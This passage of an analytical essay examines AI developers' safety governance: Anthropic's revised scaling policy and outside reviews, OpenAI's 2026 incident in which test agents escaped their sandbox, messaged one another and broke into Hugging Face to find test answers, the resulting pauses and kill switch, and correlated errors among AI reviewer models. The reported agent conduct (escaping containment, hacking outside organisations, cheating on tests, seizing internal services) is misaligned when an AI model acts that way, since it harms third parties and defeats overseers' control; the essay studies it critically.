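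Version 3 still contains two promises to delay, both only for "highly capable" models. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only until it believes it has lost its significant lead. It will also delay if all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker, so a single competitor without strong measures cancels this promise. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell if either condition is met. Uncertainty therefore favours going ahead, whereas under the old commitment it favoured stopping.

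Anthropic said in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. That leaves the chief executive and the RSO to decide at the time. Its public targets are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company says it will try not to weaken simply because it has missed a goal. In October it declared that it had met one target, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Publishing the goals and archiving old ones makes it harder to abandon them quietly, but missing a goal does not stop a release.

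### Whether one company should pause alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, those others would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

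A simplified example shows when the argument works. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals each have 100,000 customers. Anthropic's model enables one serious attack a year and each rival's model enables three, for a total of seven. If Anthropic withdraws its model and all its customers move to the rivals, the total rises to nine. If none of them move, it falls to six. Withdrawing the model reduces the number of attacks only if fewer than a third of the customers move.

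The result depends on Anthropic's model being three times safer than its rivals', a comparison Anthropic has an interest in making. The example also leaves out the race to build the next model. If rivals are hurrying partly to keep up with Anthropic, a pause could slow them too.

Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responding to Amodei's argument that Anthropic can start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible and pushing others to adopt them. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz accepts that this can work but replies that Anthropic's progress also makes its rivals race towards more powerful AI. He adds that Amodei himself admits a company can lead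 on safety from second place. If so, losing the lead would harm safety less than Anthropic's case against a pause suggests.

Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that version 3 abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism by pointing to decisions that had lost the company money or influence, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting limits on chip exports. Mowshowitz agreed that the losses were substantial, though he thought circumstances had forced several of the decisions. The decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety first, but they don't replace a commitment that outsiders could have held it to when it didn't want to slow down or stop.

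Mowshowitz had earlier complained that version 3 broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic could also change the old policy at any time, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But readers are entitled to take "we will not train" more seriously than "we plan to".

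*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, is more sympathetic. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports but noted that they rely largely on self-reporting. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If they did, the collective problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for the change would get worse.

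### A threshold revised before Anthropic met it

A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated research and development (R&D), so the threshold matters for both promises to delay. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve at twice the normal pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

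Anthropic changed the second test twice in 2026. The wording in version 3.0 could have meant either that researchers became twice as productive or that the models improved twice as fast. In April Anthropic chose the latter, which is usually harder to satisfy because researchers can double their output without doubling progress.

The July revision ruled out another way of meeting the threshold. Suppose models used to improve by 10 points a year. Without AI doing research, the pace would now have fallen to 5, but with its help the pace is still 10. AI has doubled what the pace would have been, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and that a steady pace might simply continue. This reasoning is coherent, but both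 revisions made the threshold harder to meet as the company was approaching it.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned public share sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, as the policy allows. On November 9, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think that model met the threshold, although it was uncertain.

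The revisions therefore did not keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. Meeting the threshold requires a pause only if one of the conditions involving competitors also applies. Anthropic's own plan at this level includes ambitious security research, stronger tests of its models' behaviour, and an "eyes on everything" system that would log critical development work and search it for threats from employees and AI. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy the day before its stock market debut. Zinner notes that the company was still "evaluating the implications" on November 10.

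### What outside reviewers can see and do

Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The trust can also demand a review. Otherwise, Anthropic has promised only to work towards making such reviews a regular practice. The November determination may not trigger the requirement, because Anthropic said that it had met the threshold as a company but did not say that any one model had crossed it.

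Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. The policy also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. So far the main reviewer has been METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but that companies give it free access to their models. Unnamed critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic has since promised six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff.

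*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded in October 2025 that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own employees and another by METR, whose first review served as a rehearsal. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, this time with access to an unredacted version, and drew on its own measurements of the model as well as Anthropic's evidence. METR examined two versions of the report and expected Anthropic to update the public one to match the later version.

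METR had less access when it reviewed the August 2026 Risk Report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful goals of its own. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. Still, the power to veto is hard to reconcile with the policy's promise that reviewers may publish anything except confidential information. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they doubted the methods but agreed that the risk was low.

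The clearest disagreement concerned the pace of AI research. METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed Anthropic's staff for about eleven weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15, one week after the July revision took effect, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that the company had already crossed the R&D threshold by then.

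Anthropic's public report in August had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July, so the dispute was largely about how much uncertainty the public report should have disclosed.

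Readers can't easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. If they could help other developers, there is a safety reason for the secrecy, but the secrecy also means the public has to trust a reviewer whose access Anthropic controls.

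A reviewer's disagreement cannot stop a release. Under the policy, reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, normally after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. It wants their judgements to carry weight with the public and its employees, and says it may later require the review to be complete before the board and the trust consider the report. METR's two reviews of the August 2026 report appeared that October and November. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

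## The Hugging Face attack and gates on training and internal use

A gate at public release does not prevent harm that a model causes during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. A research prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of this, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

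In its technical report, OpenAI dates the intrusion to July 11–13. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to investigate its research network, and on July 20 the two companies discovered that their investigations had found the same stolen credentials. OpenAI therefore did not learn what its agents had done until a week after the intrusion ended, when Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident.

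### A test that came before any gate

OpenAI uses these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs at release, so it has to run them before deciding on release. It switches off the filters that block dangerous requests for the tests, so the models had fewer safeguards in the laboratory than they would have had with customers. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. That figure comes from a test the company designed after the attack, and no outsider appears to have checked it.

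Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework did not close this gap. It requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, but OpenAI finds out whether a model is Critical by running tests like this one.

OpenAI described the evaluation as routine, and its technical report does not appear to name anyone who approved it. Approval may not have been required. If a company treats a kind of test as routine, each new run can start without a sign-off, even when the model is far more capable than those the sandbox was built for.

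Before the run, a reviewer could have raised concerns about tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, even without foreseeing the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 such tasks among the 898 in ExploitGym, the benchmark the company was using. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack, 93% came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took bigger and bigger risks as they kept trying. A reviewer could have asked OpenAI to remove the unsolved tasks or to give agents an acceptable way to stop. However, removing the tasks would have made it harder for testers to notice a sudden jump in ability, because one sign of such a jump is a model solving a task that no model has solved before.

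Close monitoring did not cover the test either. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had always watched its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads", which mostly meant employees' use of frontier models and the largest training runs. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". An unreleased model practising attacks with its safeguards off seems to belong in any high-risk category.

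### Six weeks of warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments. The technical report gives enough dates to reconstruct what staff knew and did.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the message board |
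| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service, which had then failed | The security team took the service offline, rebuilt it and restricted access |
| July 7 | Repairs in place | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 8 | Agents were back on the internet, apparently unnoticed | The tests continued until OpenAI began stopping them on July 19 |

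The best chance to prevent the attack may have been on June 27. By then, responders knew that the agents were using the shared service to leave messages and move around the network. OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff advised against stopping. A likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so signs of it in a log can look like evidence that the test is going well. Stopping also required a justification that continuing did not. Thiokol's engineers faced the same burden of proof when they tried to delay Challenger's launch.

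By July 5 the evidence was much stronger. The security team repaired the flaw the agents had used, reported it to the software's maker, and seems to have treated the episode as a fault in the service. OpenAI admits that it had not yet understood what the agents' behaviour meant for containment. Tests resumed two days later, and the agents regained internet access within about a day. The people deciding how to respond did not know about the message board. One team had seen it in May and responders had seen it again in June, but nobody had escalated it far enough.

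It is also unclear who could have stopped the run. OpenAI has not said whether the on-call staff could have ended it themselves, or who received their advice. In its August plan, the company promised to "clarify decision rights" for pausing work, isolating systems and approving a restart, so those rights were probably unclear in July. The shutdown was slow even after OpenAI had decided on it. The company began shutting down the tests on July 19, and by July 23 staff had reported that all work with the prototype's model family had stopped. But the company later found another version still running, which it shut down on July 29.

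OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also wrote that its usual safety governance processes had reviewed its repairs after the attack, and it named the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports. The two groups published a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own account.

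Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data had gaps, according to a passage that readers quoted on the forum LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. They were unpaid, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes, though OpenAI covered computing worth about $400,000 at its public prices. They could not run the prototype because OpenAI had locked it away, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. To get through the logs in time, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

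OpenAI also defined the period in scope for the incident as July 7–13, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators. That period starts on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the advice of June 27 and the response on July 5. Redwood Research's edition of the report gives June 26 as the first date in scope, which suggests that the investigators saw some earlier material. But they studied what the agents did, and no outsider appears to have published an account of what OpenAI's staff knew or who allowed the tests to resume.

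OpenAI could redact the report before publication. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One critic on LessWrong objected that a report should not be called independent if the company can redact it and refuse access next time. Another complained that OpenAI had limited the investigators to seven questions, which did not include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

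The findings are still useful despite these fair objections to the terms. The report shows that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack, an unflattering result for OpenAI. It also gives a reason for caution about any later review of this kind, since 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were fakes, according to noze. The redaction statement offers assurance about what OpenAI removed from the report, but not about anything the investigators never saw.

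Shortly after the attack became public, METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would do this, or at least review the company's work.

### Pauses and restarts at OpenAI

Between July and November, OpenAI paused work twice and added two lasting controls: a rule on how staff must respond to alerts, and a system called Control Room that can cut off a running job.

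| Measure | Who can stop work | Who can restart it | Must anyone outside the responsible team agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after the July attack | OpenAI | OpenAI, one workload at a time | OpenAI has described no outside approval and has not named the internal approvers |
| Alert rule, August | Safety, security and research staff on call | Not specified | Safety and security staff take part in the decision to stop |
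| September pause | OpenAI | OpenAI, after repairs and its own testing | OpenAI has described no outside approval |
| Control Room, November | A person or an automated monitor | Not specified | Someone must approve a safety case, but OpenAI has not said who |

In the first pause, right after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause made sense because the first unauthorised messages in May had come from training runs, and the prototype may have learned some of its cheating in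 training. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it tried smaller ones. It restarted that run on August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

To restart, a workload had to meet new requirements for isolation from the internet and other systems. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave priority to safety research. On August 18 many Astra workloads still did not meet the standard and remained paused, so the requirements delayed work that OpenAI wanted to do. But OpenAI wrote the standard, judged whether each workload met it, and has not said who signed off.

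Under OpenAI's new alert rule, the monitor pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule would probably have changed the result on June 27. The responders that day knew the alert was real but judged that the run could continue, and under the new rule, a real alert is enough reason to pause. The rule would have helped only if the June activity had ranked as a critical breach, and "expected to pause" still leaves some room for a team that wants to carry on. In August OpenAI was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

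OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it calculated this after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

The second pause began after another breakout, in which a research model exploited a configuration error during training and reached an outside chatbot. Reports differ on the date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives September 2, while The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives September 20. The later date fits better with OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that it resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began.

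During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The company had kept a few internet connections after the July attack for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and now trains its frontier models without internet access, using stored copies of web pages. It intends to keep this restriction until it thinks its safeguards are adequate.

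This restart was more cautious than the one on July 7 because OpenAI looked for other flaws as well as fixing the one the model had used. But the public learned of the restart only in late October, about three weeks after training resumed. NDTV reports that METR and Redwood announced the day before that they too had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. If they found them after October 1, OpenAI had resumed training with vulnerabilities that its own search had missed. If they found them earlier, OpenAI may have had outside help with its decision to restart, though it has not said that anyone outside the company had to approve that decision.

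### Control Room and safety cases for training

OpenAI announced Control Room on November 9. A researcher who starts a job must register it and obtain an identification number. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), a person or an automated monitor can withdraw that permission, and the model then stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. The researcher's own code may keep running, but without output from the model.

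In July, by comparison, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and OpenAI's decision to stop the tests. Control Room would have shortened only the time after that decision. But it could have made the last part of the shutdown much easier. A central register should show which jobs are using a model, so OpenAI would not have had to discover a forgotten version days later.

If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, all requests to the models stop until it works again. This safeguard already applied to frontier research in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a report by the Russian news outlet The Insider. The company also checks continuously for models running outside the system. Few review processes at other developers seem to include a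 similar check for work that bypasses them.

Requiring approval before a job starts may matter more than the ability to shut it down. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. The rule covers reinforcement learning as well as tests, so frontier training now has its own gate. If the rule had existed on July 7, someone would have had to argue in writing that the sandbox could contain agents that had just taken over part of it.

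How strict this gate is depends on details that OpenAI has not made public. The head of an evaluation team might approve the team's own safety cases, or a separate safety group might do it. A single safety case might cover one run of one model or all hacking tests for a year. If it covers a year, a much more capable model could start work under an approval meant for its predecessor. It is also unclear what a researcher must do before re-registering a stopped job under a new number. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room, and no figures on how often staff use it or how many stops were false alarms.

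### Anthropic's incidents and pause

Anthropic had a similar problem. METR noted in July that the company had reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests that it had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The incidents went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest one about three months after it happened. At both developers, the harm came from tests meant to inform decisions about safety.

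In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of August 31, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks and tools with which a model trains, for several weeks. Pausing only the riskier environments is less disruptive than stopping a whole training run, as OpenAI did, and may be enough if the company sorts them correctly. But a list of high-risk environments might well have left out the ordinary task that led to OpenAI's first trouble in May, which was filling in a spreadsheet that relied on files the agent could not reach.

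### California's lawsuit

In mid-November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It names both the company and the nonprofit that houses the board's safety committee.

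Two of the state's allegations bear directly on internal gates. The first is that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The second is that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI then obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all these incidents, and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

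These are allegations, and the court does not appear to have ruled on any of them by early December. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December. The account OpenAI published in August already conflicts with the complaint in places. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", whereas OpenAI attributed it to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between them. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own alert started the investigation and that it told Hugging Face who was responsible. OpenAI has also stressed that the attack did not affect its customers' data.

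The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without a list of the incidents, because a loss of control could be an agent opening a forbidden web page or taking over a company's servers. The Tribune reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but this number can't be used to check the figure of 80, because one incident can affect several organisations and others may affect none.

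To prove that OpenAI broke its own policies, the state will need to identify the rules that applied to the advice of June 27 or the restart of July 7. OpenAI may be able to reply that no rule required anyone to stop or approve those tests. That reply could help the company against this allegation, but it would also support the state's broader claim that nobody was supervising the tests properly. The state is asking for an injunction as well as penalties. If the court grants the injunction, it could set conditions for future testing that OpenAI would not be able to change on its own.

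## AI models as reviewers of other AI models

METR and Redwood Research needed a model's help to get through the logs of the Hugging Face attack. AI developers have a similar problem. Their models write more code and produce more test results than staff can check, so developers increasingly use another model to check them.

A model may look for faults in code that a coding agent has written. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a plugin from OpenAI that lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, send its work to OpenAI's agent, Codex, for review. A model may also decide whether an agent can run each command. In safety tests, models grade answers and search transcripts for bad behaviour. Claude has reviewed part of an Anthropic Risk Report, and Meta has handed much of its review of new features to an AI system.

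An AI reviewer's independence depends less on who pays it or can dismiss it than on what it shares with the model it reviews, such as the weights, the training data, the developer or the conversation in which the work took place. Anything they share can lead both to miss the same fault.

### When two reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose two models check the code for Heron, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they tend to miss the same faults, the share is higher:

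both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of faults that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two always miss the same faults. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, when the developer may have been counting on 1%.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of models that label products for online shops, provides some measured correlations. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family, and 0.34 between judges from different families. If Heron's reviewers behaved the same way, they would miss the following:

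| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.34 (different families) | 41 |
| 0.53 (same family) | 58 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 100 |

Choosing the second reviewer from a different model family would catch 17 more faults per 1,000 than choosing one from the same family, but about four times as many faults would still get through as if the reviewers' errors were independent. These errors may be correlated differently for code than for shop products.

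Software engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before they had AI reviewers. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program in the hope that their mistakes won't coincide. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs still failed together.

AI models may have more in common than those teams did. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that models from different companies make similar errors because they have similar designs, learn from much of the same internet text, and are trained on human feedback in similar ways. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Those figures probably overstate the problem for code review, because when something unlikely happens, all forecasters who called it unlikely are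 wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned separately.

### Reviewing one's own work

The least independent arrangement is for a model to write something and then judge it in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI this way. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch (a change to fix a software fault), then rated whether it was correct, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the patch appeared in the user's message.

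Models rated their own work more favourably in the original conversation than in a new one, especially when the work was bad. A randomly chosen working patch would be rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time when the model rated them in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when it wrote and rated each patch in a single reply. In another experiment, models reviewing in the original conversation were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the project. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and giving it more time to reason did not reliably help.

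Starting a new conversation is an easy precaution, but it may not always help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Claude was only slightly better at finding them in a new session than in the original one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Finding a planted error is a different task from rating a whole patch, so this result doesn't refute Khullar and colleagues. They also warn that a company that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of other people's code, where the bias is weak or absent, may overestimate how well the reviewer will judge its own.

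A model that reviews its own answer in a new conversation still has the same weights, and it may favour its own style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding the models' names didn't solve this, and the bias was about 8% smaller when the names were shown.

The evidence that judges favour related models is less consistent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured answers from their own model family, even after adjustment for answer quality. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges marked health answers against written criteria. One of Google's Gemma models overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while Meta's Llama models did not strongly favour their own answers or those of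 related models. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of such favouritism, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant effect in any of three model families.

The task may explain some of the disagreement. In the study with written criteria, bias was relatively low for criteria that a judge could verify, such as whether an answer followed an instruction. A developer can therefore reduce the bias by asking "Did the agent delete a file outside its folder?" instead of "Did the agent behave responsibly?" But a developer can't write such a question for a danger that nobody has thought of.

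### Two models, one source of evidence

Two unrelated reviewers can make the same mistake if they rely on the same faulty record. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, separated this problem from the choice of model. In their simulation, agents proposed actions such as changing a database or restarting a job, and two checks had to approve each action. Sometimes the data was out of date. For example, a manager might have withdrawn permission for a change that the reviewer's copy still showed as approved.

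Zheng and colleagues varied whether the second check used a different model, a separate source of data, or both. The table shows how many unsafe proposals passed both checks:

| | Both checks use the same source | Second check uses a separate source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced unsafe approvals by about 41 percentage points, while changing the model reduced them by 11. Some of that 11-point reduction may have come from the second model being stricter in general, rather than from independence. On the shared data, it wrongly rejected 31% of safe proposals, compared with 12% for the first model.

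The experiment used small models that run on a single computer, and its result did not hold for a set of questions about financial documents. The result still suggests a weakness in reviews of safety tests. If two models review the same summary of Heron's results, and it leaves out the runs that crashed, neither review can account for those runs. Giving one of the models the original logs may help more than adding a third model.

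### A reviewer from another developer

Using another company's model reduces the overlap in errors, but usually not by much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the smaller one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

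After accounting for differences such as accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies on the smaller leaderboard, and 6.6 points more often on the larger one. Most of the agreement therefore remained when the companies were different. These figures can't be used directly in the formula for Heron's reviewers, because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

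Agreement on wrong answers is a particular problem when one model grades another. The judge marks the other model's wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong if the judge itself is mistaken. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. If a developer's newest model is better than any available judge, the judge would probably underrate it.

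Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in mistakes directly. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. In simplified form, it is:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose again that Heron's two reviewers are each right 90% of the time. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. With the correlation of 0.5 from the earlier example, they agree on 91%, and the similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gave and how confident it was.

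Goel and colleagues had nine AI models mark 39 models' answers to thousands of difficult questions, without giving the judges an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model correct on 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

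Both studies found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues saw this among 130 models. If the trend has continued, a reviewer model from another company adds less independence now than it did then. But both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, and the models they tested are now old.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six developers and found an average error correlation of 0.43 on 41 questions, which fell to 0.21 under a different scoring method. For Heron, 4.9% of faults would get past both reviewers at a correlation of 0.43, and 2.9% at 0.21. Anyone who measures the independence of two models should therefore also say who marked the answers.

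Song's experiment comes closer to real code review. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two separate reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a more independent one. A cheaper model from Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The study is a preprint by a single author, and the records of Claude's sessions are incomplete.

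A developer might respond by adding more models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By a standard statistical formula, the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes.

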